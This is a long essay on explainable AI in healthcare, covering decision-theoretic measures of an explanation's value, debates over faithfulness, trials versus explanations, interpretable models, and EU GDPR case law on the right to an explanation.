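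As an invented example, suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients with a bad cough, and 300 of them have a bacterial infection that antibiotics would cure. The problem has these elements:

- **Actions:** the clinician can treat the patient with antibiotics or not.
- **Uncertain state:** the patient either has the infection or doesn't, and the clinician can't be sure which.
- **Signals:** the clinician sees the patient's symptoms and test results (the model's inputs), the model's prediction, and possibly an explanation.
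- **Scoring rule:** a right decision earns one point and a wrong decision earns nothing.

The evaluator also needs to know how often each combination of signals occurs with each state, which in practice requires records of past patients and their outcomes.

A clinician who ignored all the signals would do best by never prescribing, and would be right 70% of the time. By contrast, an ideal reasoner knows exactly how often each pattern of symptoms and results goes with the infection. For each patient, this reasoner works out the probability of infection and takes the action with the higher expected score. Suppose the ideal reasoner is right 88% of the time. Nobody could avoid the remaining errors with these inputs, because some infected and uninfected patients have the same symptoms and results.

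In symbols, if *V* stands for the signals, *a* for the action, *s* for the state and *u* for the score, the ideal reasoner's performance is

R(V) = average over V of [ max over a of E( u(a, s) | V ) ].

With the patient's inputs, R is 88%. With no signals at all, it is 70%.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Hullman and colleagues then prove something that looks bad for explainable AI. If software computes an explanation from the inputs and the prediction, as SHAP and LIME do, the explanation is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has both. The proof is short:

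1. Once the inputs and the prediction are fixed, so is the explanation.
2. Seeing the explanation therefore leaves the ideal reasoner's probability of infection unchanged.
3. The same probability leads to the same choice, and so to the same expected score.

This follows from a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1953. A signal produced by processing another, without any further knowledge of the state, is never more valuable than the original. The random sampling in SHAP makes no difference, because the random numbers carry no information about the patient. The model's prediction also has no value to the ideal reasoner, since software computes it from the inputs too.

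Real clinicians may not have seen every input, and an explanation that includes an overlooked test result gives them new information. Hullman and colleagues describe two ways an explanation might help even clinicians who have seen everything. First, some clinicians misread the evidence. A tired clinician with forty test results may not work out what they imply together, and an attribution may make the important ones easier to use. Second, some clinicians know roughly what the evidence implies but choose badly, perhaps for lack of time, and an explanation can help them judge when to accept the prediction. If a heat map for a collapsed lung highlights the chest drain, a radiologist who knows what the drain is for can discount the model's answer.

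In the second case, the explanation helps only because the radiologist already knows something about lungs. Someone without relevant knowledge has no basis for questioning the prediction or the explanation, and could benefit only from a direct statement such as "this prediction has a 60% chance of being right". In her blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such statements as part of explainable AI.

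Explanations may still be useful, but the theorem shows that anyone who sells one of this kind is relying on a particular human limitation, and ought to be able to say which one.

### Three values of an explanation

To find out whether an explanation helps, the clinic could run an experiment that randomly selects which clinicians see it. Suppose clinicians who see only the prediction are right 78% of the time, and those who also see the explanation are right 81% of the time. Hullman and colleagues define three quantities that put this result in context.

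| Value | What it compares | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | An ideal reasoner with the inputs, and the best fixed choice | 88 − 70 = 18 points |
| Potential complementary | An ideal reasoner with the inputs and the clinicians' judgements, and one with only their judgements | 88 − 78 = 10 points |
| Behavioural | Clinicians with the explanation, and clinicians without it | 81 − 78 = 3 points |

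The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from information about individual patients. If it had been 2 points instead of 18, even an excellent explanation could have added little, and researchers would have learned almost nothing about the explanation from an experiment that found no benefit. Hullman and colleagues therefore want researchers to calculate this value before they pay for a study with people.

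The potential complementary value takes into account what clinicians already get right. Hullman's post describes collecting their judgements before they have used the model. In this clinic the prediction is already on the screen, so the natural starting point is the decisions they make with it. An ideal reasoner who saw only those decisions could do no better than copy them, which would be right 78% of the time. With the inputs as well, the reasoner could be right 88% of the time, provided that the clinicians know nothing relevant beyond the inputs. If they can also see that a patient looks very ill, the best possible accuracy may be higher.

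The explanation therefore adds 3 points of a possible 10. Information in the patients' records worth the other 7 points still goes unused, so the clinic might look for a better explanation or train its staff to use this one. The result could have been negative if the explanation had led clinicians to follow bad advice.

Hullman and colleagues calculated that knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material reduced an ideal reasoner's average percentage error in estimating its price by about 24 points. If the reasoner already had people's own estimates, the same facts reduced the error by only 9 points, because the estimates already contained much of that information.

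A ceiling like the 88% is harder to find for medical images. Almost every X-ray is unique, so a reasoner who had memorised the records would seem to be right every time. To avoid this, Hullman and colleagues group similar cases until the reasoner does about as well on new records as on the old ones. The resulting ceiling depends partly on the grouping and is only an estimate of what an ideal reasoner could do.

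### Useful falsehoods

The obvious objection to judging explanations by what people can do with them is Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which gives sensible colourings for right answers and silly ones for wrong answers. People could use the colourings to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the behavioural measure would count them as good explanations even though they are false.

The user-centred view does not have to reward whatever people like. Freiesleben and König oppose explanations designed to look intuitive as strongly as Jacovi and Goldberg do, and they distinguish a model's actual reasons from good reasons that someone could give for the same output. If a pleasing explanation led clinicians to accept wrong predictions, it would lower the clinicians' score.

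Jacovi and Goldberg's system has to detect when the model is wrong. If its developers could do that, they could simply correct the prediction or show a warning. The colours help people because they carry true information about the model's reliability, although they present it as false information about words. A defender of the user-centred view can say that the colours work well as a warning but are misleadingly labelled.

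Nyrup and Robinson's definition of a good explanation faces a cruder version of the objection. Suppose relatives who believe in astrology ask why a model predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the explanation's only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness. An astrological account could then count as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but answer that coherence is rarely the only purpose. People usually want a story that is also true, and giving relatives only a comforting one would be paternalistic and possibly manipulative. Nyrup and Robinson think this ethical criticism is stronger than insisting that astrology never explains anything.

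These replies seem right, but they bring truth back as one of the purposes. More recent versions of the view do so explicitly. Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, argue that an explanation's quality depends both on technical properties such as faithfulness and on people's goals, tools and circumstances. *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), a contribution from the US Food and Drug Administration that does not represent the agency's policy, proposes testing explanations of medical AI for consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, in that order.

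A separate test of faithfulness is also worth keeping. The experiment measured the 3-point gain only for the clinic's current patients and model, and a false explanation may stop helping when either changes.

### Badly chosen tasks

The scoring rule in the clinic treated a missed infection and a needless prescription as equally bad. Suppose that clinicians make 110 errors of each kind without the explanation, but miss 140 infections and write only 50 needless prescriptions with it. Total errors fall from 220 to 190, which is the improvement from 78% to 81%.

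Now suppose that a missed infection does five times as much harm as a needless prescription. The errors then do 660 units of harm without the explanation (110 × 5 + 110) and 750 with it (140 × 5 + 50). Even ignoring the explanation and giving everyone antibiotics would do less harm than using it, at 700 units. With these figures, the explanation makes the clinic's decisions worse whenever a missed infection does more than twice as much harm as a needless prescription.

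An example from Hullman and colleagues shows how easily a scoring rule can reward bad decisions. The rule deducts 100 points for a biopsy if the patient doesn't have the disease and nothing if the patient does, while not ordering a biopsy always loses 10 points. A doctor who maximized the expected score would order a biopsy only if the chance of disease were above 90%, a threshold few patients would accept.

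Hullman and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for many scoring rules and reporting the worst result, which protects against one bad choice of rule. But if the set includes extreme rules, under which hardly any information would change the decision, the worst result will be close to zero for almost any explanation, so somebody with medical knowledge still has to say which rules are reasonable.

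They also concede that some decisions don't fit the framework. Past records may be a poor guide to an investment in an unusual new company, and some people's aims are too individual for a common score. The framework is also hard to apply to uses that nobody foresaw, for which faithfulness is a more attractive standard. But when a hospital buys a system for one particular decision, the task is often fairly clear, and a supplier who can't specify it has a weak claim that the explanation will help.

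### Explanations as a duty

People may also be entitled to an explanation that does not improve any decision. One reader of Hullman's post imagined an AI counsellor that correctly advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it. If she learned that the reason was the department's mistreatment of women, she might enrol out of indignation and be worse off by the counsellor's measure. The reader thought she should be told anyway. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the decision problem may be wrong.

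In this example, the explanation does help the student decide, because it reveals something she cares about that the score leaves out. The objection is harder to answer if the recipient can do nothing with the explanation. The relatives of the patient in the coma may have no decision left to make, but most people would think the hospital still owes them a truthful account of why it expects no recovery.

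Philosophers disagree about where the duty to explain comes from. Medical ethics traditionally has four principles: do good, avoid harm, respect patients' autonomy and be just. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) argues for a fifth, that doctors should use only explicable AI models, against critics who think the original four already cover the matter. If the critics are right, hospitals owe explanations because of what these do for patients, such as helping them make their own choices. That is compatible with the user-centred view. If explicability matters in its own right, a score that measures only whether explanations improve decisions will miss part of their value.

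The objection is strongest against the decision-theoretic version of the view. It is weaker against Nyrup and Robinson's version, in which understanding what happened to a relative can itself be the purpose of an explanation. It also gives little support to the model-centred view, because a hospital would hardly meet its duty to the relatives by giving them a list of weights. *The Right to Explanation in AI* (2025) summarises the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's four principles for explainable AI. One requires that an explanation accurately describe how the system reached its conclusion, and another requires that the intended recipient understand it.

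## The case for proving that the system works and not relying on explanations

The model-centred and user-centred views disagree about what makes an explanation good, but both assume explanations are worth having. Some critics of explainable AI in medicine reject that assumption, at least for opaque models. They think that before trusting a system, a hospital should ask for evidence that patients do better when doctors use it, and that suppliers are wrong to offer explanations as a reason for trust.

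### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential argument of this kind in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, although nobody is certain why it helps. They had good reason to use both drugs because patients got better. London concludes that doctors should also judge a diagnostic model by its tested accuracy when medicine lacks a secure theory of causes, as it often does. Refusing an accurate model because it is opaque would leave some diseases undiagnosed.

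London adds that attractive theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. London wants developers to test a model against the alternatives, and regulators then to approve it for a specific task, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions.

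In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) objects that treatments differ from decisions. A doctor who doesn't know how lithium works can still explain why she prescribed it, for example because it has helped patients with similar symptoms. A diagnostic model takes over part of that reasoning, so Buijsman thinks it is more like an MRI scanner, whose workings engineers can explain in detail.

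This weakens the analogy, but much of London's argument still holds. The doctor trusts lithium because of its record, and she can trust a well-tested model for the same reason. But she can't explain why the model puts one patient at 34% and the next at 12%, whereas with lithium, her own diagnosis explains why one patient gets the drug and another doesn't.

A good record also requires more than a high test score. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, discusses the "computational reliabilism" of Durán and Jongsma, who hold that people may believe an opaque system's results if the process behind them is reliable. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a test and still fail this standard, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality. That seems sensible,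 but even reliabilists then need to know something about what information a model uses.

### Explaining one patient's result

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam criticised the sales promise more directly in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). Ghassemi and her colleagues think explanation methods can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour but not for deciding about one patient, according to the summary by Cinà, Röber and colleagues in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025). Doctors usually can't tell whether an individual explanation is sensible, so they fall back on intuition.

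Suppose a heat map highlights the lower left lung, where the doctor can see a faint shadow. She will probably assume that the model responded to the shadow, but it may have responded to a quirk of the scanner in the same area. The map shows where the model found something relevant, not what it found or whether that should have mattered. Da Silva, in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the same critics also worry that people fill such gaps with their own stories and use them to justify decisions they would have made anyway.

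*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) similarly argues that a post-hoc method gives the doctor "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the system works, because it only approximates the black box. Changing a few pixels can also produce a very different explanation, which even experts may be unable to account for.

Babic and colleagues also doubt suppliers' frequent claim that explanations make it easier to find out who or what was responsible for an error. After a mistake, an investigator would have only an approximate reconstruction of what the model did. If the product chains several opaque components together, she would have to combine several of these. A rule requiring explanations could also keep the most accurate models off the market, especially those for images and genetic data, because simple models approximate them poorly.

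Babic and colleagues would rather have regulators ask how a device performs when its intended users operate it, and require well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. But they note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared most medical AI by a route that requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market and usually doesn't require a trial. So in 2021 the evidence that was supposed to make explanations unnecessary was often missing as well.

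They also suggest letting users vary the inputs and see how the output changes, which is hard to distinguish from producing counterfactual explanations by hand. Their objection seems to be to ready-made rationales, though they accept even these as a source of hypotheses for researchers.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the criticism of single-case explanations applies mostly to images, because a pixel means nothing by itself, while an entry in a patient's record, such as a glucose level, has a clear meaning. In the invented hospital, a doctor who saw that 14 points came from the hour of a blood test would not need to guess what the model had recognised. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Experiments on clinicians can test this claim.

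### A trial in breast screening

A recent Swedish trial is a good example of the evidence that both London and Babic and colleagues want. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI software determined whether one or two radiologists read it and helped them detect cancers.

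The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to check that AI did not make screening much worse. The researchers had set a limit of 20% more interval cancers, and the results were compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

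Screening with AI also detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, without causing more false alarms. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. But the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial doesn't show that radiologists can do without explanations, because the software gives them more than a verdict. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* identifies the software as version 1.7.0 of Transpara, a commercial product. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital mammography*, this version gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious calcifications and soft-tissue lesions on the images. The "detection support" in the trial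 therefore probably meant showing radiologists these marks.

A mark shows the radiologist where to look, and she can then judge the spot herself. It doesn't show how the network calculated the score. The mark may or may not count as an explanation, since it resembles a heat map but is also part of the answer to "where might there be a cancer?"

The trial compared the whole arrangement with ordinary double reading. No group used the same software without marks or with a fuller explanation, so the trial doesn't show what difference either would have made. It is strong evidence that a hospital can introduce a neural network safely without a full account of its reasoning, but weaker evidence about a system like the one that gives the 34% readmission risk, because a doctor can't check that figure by looking at the patient.

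### Replacing the opaque model

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, shares the critics' distrust of post-hoc explanations but proposes a different remedy. The title of Rudin's 2019 paper tells developers to stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and "use interpretable models instead". The invented hospital would then replace the network with a scorecard rather than run a trial of it.

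The downside of using a more explainable model depends on how much accuracy the hospital would lose. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke-prediction model that is as readable as doctors' usual scoring methods and matched the most accurate machine-learning algorithms. In a later paper, Buijsman reports that studies have found no clear general rule that more explainable models are less accurate.

One reason is that many different models, together called a Rashomon set, may predict almost equally well on the same data. If the set contains a simple model, the hospital can use that one with almost no loss of accuracy. But Da Silva points out that the set isn't guaranteed to contain one. Babic and colleagues think simple models do well when the data consist of relatively few meaningful facts about each patient, and less well on images or genetic sequences. Rudin's advice therefore suits the readmission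 model better than it suits mammography.

In a well-known case, researchers trained a neural network to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, and it gave asthmatics a lower risk than other patients. Their risk looked lower because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. The researchers preferred a less accurate but transparent model because they could see the weight it gave to asthma and correct it.

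London, by contrast, argues that the network was right about who would die under normal care, but that it would be a mistake to use its predictions to decide who needed care in the first place, which is a different question. He would therefore restrict each model to the task for which developers have validated it.

London is right that the prediction was not false. But if a hospital had planned to use the network to decide which patients to send home, a trial would have exposed the problem only after asthmatics had come to harm. Inspecting the model first is much safer. Cinà and colleagues argue more generally that trials are slow and expensive, and that explanations can help developers discard implausible models before starting one. They think hospitals need not choose between explanation and evaluation, since they can demand both.

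### Averages and changing patients

A trial also measures average performance, while a doctor has to decide about one patient. Suppose a diagnostic model is right for 900 of the 1,000 patients in a trial, but for only 26 of the 50 who have a rare kidney disease. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but a doctor treating someone with the disease would be relying on a model that is wrong for almost half of such patients.

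The researchers could find this problem by analysing patients with the disease separately, but only if they thought to. A doctor who knows the disease might also spot the problem from a faithful explanation, just as a radiologist who knows what a chest drain is for can recognise the problem when the drain is highlighted.

Cinà and colleagues add that trials often recruit unrepresentative patients and that their results go out of date. Both problems affect drugs too, but a model can also lose reliability when hospitals change how they collect data. Sánchez describes a sepsis model already in clinical use that performed poorly when independent researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

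This example supports the critics of explanations as much as the defenders, because researchers found the problem by comparing predictions with outcomes. London and Da Silva both want hospitals or outside auditors to keep checking systems once they are in use. Such checks are a good way to deal with drift if somebody pays for them and acts on the results.

Explanations may still make users more alert between audits. In an experiment by Spatola that Buijsman's later paper describes, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot's help. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and they kept relying on it after its answers got worse.

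### Outcome-based and procedural reasons

Buijsman's later paper divides the reasons for requiring explanations into two kinds. Outcome-based reasons are that explanations lead to better decisions. Procedural reasons are that people should get explanations even if the decisions would be just as good without them. Most philosophers who disagree with London have given procedural reasons, but Buijsman argues that explanations matter even to someone who cares only about outcomes.

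The argument is that an accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. In one study Buijsman cites, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, and spent less time on the task. The more accurate system seems to have made them careless.

People also need reasons to correct mistakes. A patient may accept every fact in her record but think the model weighed them badly. She can't make that case without knowing how it weighed them. Engineers who want to stop an error from recurring have a similar problem, although they can sometimes work out the cause from a pattern in the outputs.

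The study of recruiters is a good argument against judging a system by the model's accuracy alone, but not against trials, which can measure the decisions people make with the model. Babic and colleagues ask for such trials, and the Swedish trial measured what happened to women when radiologists used the software. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system produces better results in practice, there is no outcome-based reason to prefer a less accurate, explainable process.

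Buijsman also acknowledges that in most experiments, feature attributions and counterfactuals have improved people's decisions little or not at all, and suggests this is because they don't yet give people real understanding. If so, the outcome-based argument mainly supports explanations that developers have yet to invent, and gives a hospital little reason to buy the current ones.

Explanations don't seem necessary for showing that a model is biased, though discrimination is another possible reason to want them. A model can be accurate overall and still treat some groups unfairly. Buijsman describes a reply by the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who argues that researchers can detect bias by comparing outcomes across groups, without understanding the model. Da Silva notes that researchers have already found biases in unexplained medical AI. An explanation might help them find the cause.

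### Is there a moral right to an explanation?

The best-known procedural argument is Kate Vredenburgh's defence of a right to explanation (2022). As Buijsman describes it, the right rests on "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to look after their own interests when institutions make decisions about them. They need to know the rules in advance so that they can pursue their goals, and afterwards they need to be able to challenge mistakes and unfairness. A trial can show that an institution's decisions are good on average, but it doesn't give any individual this ability. (Whether the law grants such a right is a separate question.)

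Jocelyn Maclure makes a related argument from public reason, an idea that Da Silva takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. Roughly, people with power over others must justify its use with reasons that everyone affected could accept as legitimate. London and others point out that human judgement is often opaque too. Maclure replies that people work within institutions, such as courts and systems of administrative review, that supply reasons when individuals fail to. Opaque AI has no equivalent, so Maclure wants the law to require organisations to be able to explain algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities.

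Da Silva answers that medicine already has such institutions. Before a hospital uses a device, researchers may have tested it in trials, a regulator may have reviewed its safety, and a public health system may have assessed whether it is worth the money. These checks can justify using a tool without showing how it works. For example, patients can give informed consent to lithium even though their doctors can't explain its mechanism.

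Da Silva also imagines a tool that outperforms the average clinician in diverse settings for years, under regular audits. A SHAP analysis then produces odd results about which inputs matter. Da Silva would investigate the results but leave the tool on the market. That seems right given the tool's record, although few real products are likely to have such a record.

The weakness in Da Silva's answer is that it justifies using the tool but not a particular result. Suppose a hospital is short of dialysis machines and uses a model of kidney damage to decide who gets one. A patient who asks why someone else came first will learn little from hearing that a regulator approved the model.

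Da Silva thinks opaque models could meet a common standard for rationing, which requires public, relevant reasons and a chance to appeal. Babic and colleagues disagree, though they oppose a general demand for explanations. For rationing, they would use an interpretable model with rules fixed in advance and give up some accuracy for fairness. Their position seems stronger, because it is hard to appeal a decision without knowing what counted against you.

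The case for a moral right to an explanation is weaker when the model only helps with a diagnosis. Patient and doctor both want the right answer, and few patients would choose a less accurate test because they could follow its calculations. Da Silva explicitly defends only "at least lower risk" opaque systems. Blackman reviews arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

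### Keeping doctors in control

Cinà and colleagues worry more broadly that doctors may end up just carrying out the recommendations of systems that trials have shown to work. Validation can't prevent this loss of control, because a trial measures whether recommendations work, not whether anyone can question them. They compare AI with radiography machines, which only specialists may operate, partly because someone has to know how the machines can fail. They also think AI needs more oversight than other treatments because it can spread quickly and be biased against particular groups.

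An explanation gives a doctor control only if it helps her notice when the model is wrong, and Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam deny that current methods do this for individual patients. Buijsman suggests avoiding the problem by giving AI a different role. One experimental system for sepsis proposes hypotheses and further tests instead of telling doctors whether a patient has it. The doctors then make the diagnosis from test results they understand, and can explain it without mentioning the AI.

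In another of Buijsman's examples, a health insurer lets its software approve claims but not reject them. If a claim scores too low for automatic payment, an employee assesses it without help from the AI and can explain any refusal. This protects the people most likely to want an explanation. The insurer also checks the approved claims for accuracy.

The invented hospital could similarly have its model suggest what to check before a patient goes home, without displaying the 34%. The doctor could then justify her decision by what she found. She would still depend partly on the model, because if it failed to suggest an important test, she might never notice.

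## What the law requires an explanation to do

Suppliers promise that explainable AI will help their customers comply with the law. In the European Union, the main laws to check this promise against are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024. In the United States, a rule about medical devices gives suppliers of clinical software a different reason to explain it.

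### What the GDPR provides

Four parts of the GDPR matter here. "Controller" is its word for the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data.

- Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract makes necessary, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.
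- Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask a controller whether it makes such decisions about them. If it does, they can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.
- Article 12 requires the controller to give this information concisely, intelligibly and in plain language.
- Recital 71 lists safeguards for automated decisions, including the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached".

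A recital is an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties by itself. Articles 15 and 22 don't use the word "explanation", so lawyers disagreed about whether a right to an explanation existed.

### The dispute over whether the right existed

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR gave people no right to an explanation of an individual decision. The European Parliament had wanted to include that right in the binding safeguards, but the final text left it in the recital. They also pointed out that Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to give people the same "meaningful information" as Article 15, but around the time they collect the data, usually before there is any decision to explain. If the phrase means the same in all three articles, a controller only has to give a general description of its system. The invented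 hospital could tell a patient that its model uses age, past admissions and test results, without saying why she got 34%.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it makes sense to the person who receives it and helps them use their rights. They also doubted that explaining a system is separate from explaining a decision, because someone who knows a model's full logic and their own data can work out the result. A person could realistically do this with a scorecard, but hardly with a network that has millions of weights.

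In the same year, Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale thought that the right might disappoint people even if it existed. They distinguished two kinds of explanation. A model-centric explanation describes the whole model, for example its purpose, its training data, its accuracy and the factors that generally matter. A subject-centric explanation starts from one person's data. The hospital patient might learn from it which changes to her record would have lowered her score, which past patients resembled her most, or how often the model is wrong about people like her.

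The terms "model-centric" and "subject-centric" sound like the model-centred and user-centred views, but they describe what an explanation is about, not how to judge it. A subject-centric explanation can be false, and a model-centric one can be very useful to an auditor.

Edwards and Veale thought subject-centric explanations were more promising for individuals. Software can often produce them by probing a model from outside, which makes it easier to protect trade secrets. But Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information they lack the time or expertise to use. They put more hope in other parts of the GDPR, such as the duty to assess the risks of some kinds of processing before it starts.

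### The ten-euro phone contract

The argument over whether there is a right to an explanation largely ended in February 2025 with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a judgment of the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to an Austrian customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough.

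CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from telling her more. It had already given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this information did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score, and that the company had broken Article 15(1)(h).

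CK won, but she still received nothing. The city council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although it had added nothing since the ruling. CK sued again, and Vienna's Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's minimum list was:

- the personal data about CK that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
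- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value (an invented example would be treating everyone aged 30 to 39 alike)

The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check what the company had told her.

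The information CK received suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's account was factually wrong. The company seemed to have explained a different result from the one used against her. The court therefore asked the CJEU how much the company had to disclose, and whether CK had to be able to verify it.

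### An explanation has to be true and usable

The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", whose translations differ in sense across the GDPR's official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions suggest that the information must be useful, the Romanian that it must be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish that it must be important. The German and English words can mean that the information is intelligible or that it has some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so a controller cannot choose to meet only the easiest one.

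The judges then reasoned that, for a solely automated decision, the main purpose of the information is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Citing recital 71 in support, they concluded in paragraph 57 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of its result. This is much closer to Selbst and Powles's view than to that of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, because a general description of the system would not explain CK's result.

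Paragraph 58 requires the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. The explanation must therefore be accurate about the model as well as easy to understand. A clear account of a calculation that Dun & Bradstreet did not use to assess CK would not be enough. If the company's actual assessment of CK differed from the result it gave her, paragraph 65 requires the company to explain the difference.

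The explanation must also be intelligible to the person who receives it. Under paragraph 59, a controller can't comply merely by handing over a complex formula, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Under paragraph 61, people must be able to understand which of their personal data the controller used, and the controller must explain the system even if it is complex.

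Neither main view in the philosophical dispute satisfies this standard alone. A controller who sent a patient Erasmus and colleagues' deduction of a mammogram grade from a network's weights would not comply, even if the deduction were true. A controller who sent her a simple and helpful story about a calculation that never took place would not comply either. The judges' idea of usefulness is also narrower than most versions of the user-centred view. They asked only whether people can understand an explanation well enough to use their rights, not whether it raises trust or leads to better decisions.

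Paragraph 62 suggests one way to meet both requirements. The Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. In a hypothetical example, the company might tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. The company can check this by running the model on the altered data, so the statement can be exactly true even if the model is too complex to describe.

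But the judges wrote that the Vienna court "could" accept such an explanation, so they didn't approve every counterfactual. Martens and colleagues imagined a bank that hides from an applicant that it would have approved a man. That bank would probably fail the requirement in paragraph 61, because the applicant would not learn that the bank had used her sex.

It is less certain that feature attributions meet the legal requirement. The Vienna court asked whether CK was entitled to know the influence of each input on her score, and the judges did not adopt that as a fixed requirement. A list such as +14, +8 and +2 is concise and shows which data mattered, but a person who wants to contest the result would also need to know the baseline and what the points mean. LIME's simple formula is also not the procedure that the controller "actually applied". The judges did not decide how much approximation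 the law allows. Until a court does, a controller would be safer with an interpretable model, or with counterfactuals tested on the model itself.

### Who checks that the explanation is true

CK could judge for herself whether an explanation was clear but not whether it was true, and the CJEU gave her no general right to everything she would need to verify it. A different part of Article 15 gives her access to her personal data, so she can check that they are correct.

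The judges held that a controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would endanger a trade secret, and the judges held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

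Although the formula would be useless to CK as an explanation, a judge's expert might therefore still use it to check the short explanation. This division of labour seems sensible, since few customers could test a model even if they had it.

The law also limits what a supplier can promise. Compliance software like FICO's could well draft the sentence a customer receives. But if the controller explains the wrong score, as Dun & Bradstreet seems to have done, even the most faithful explanation method would not make the controller compliant. The controller also needs records of which model, data and result it used for each decision.

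### When a doctor makes the decision

Article 22 covers solely automated decisions, while in medicine a clinician usually decides. The most relevant ruling is the same court's from December 2023 on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores, and that the banks buying them made the decisions. The judges held instead that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency would not have to explain it.

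Suppose the invented hospital's software books a home visit for every patient with a risk of at least 20%. A patient at 18% gets no visit, and no human has considered her case. Article 22 probably covers this as an automated decision if going without the visit affects her significantly. It probably does not apply if a doctor reads the score, examines the patient and then decides when to send her home.

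If a doctor follows the score almost every time, the score might count as the decision, by analogy with the SCHUFA ruling. But that ruling concerned contracts and a score bought from an outside company, and it is not clear that courts would extend it to clinical advice.

Human involvement in a decision must at least be real. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a case in which four Uber drivers challenged the closure of their accounts, which software had flagged for possible fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. By the same reasoning, a doctor's signature would not be enough if she had no basis for departing from a model's score.

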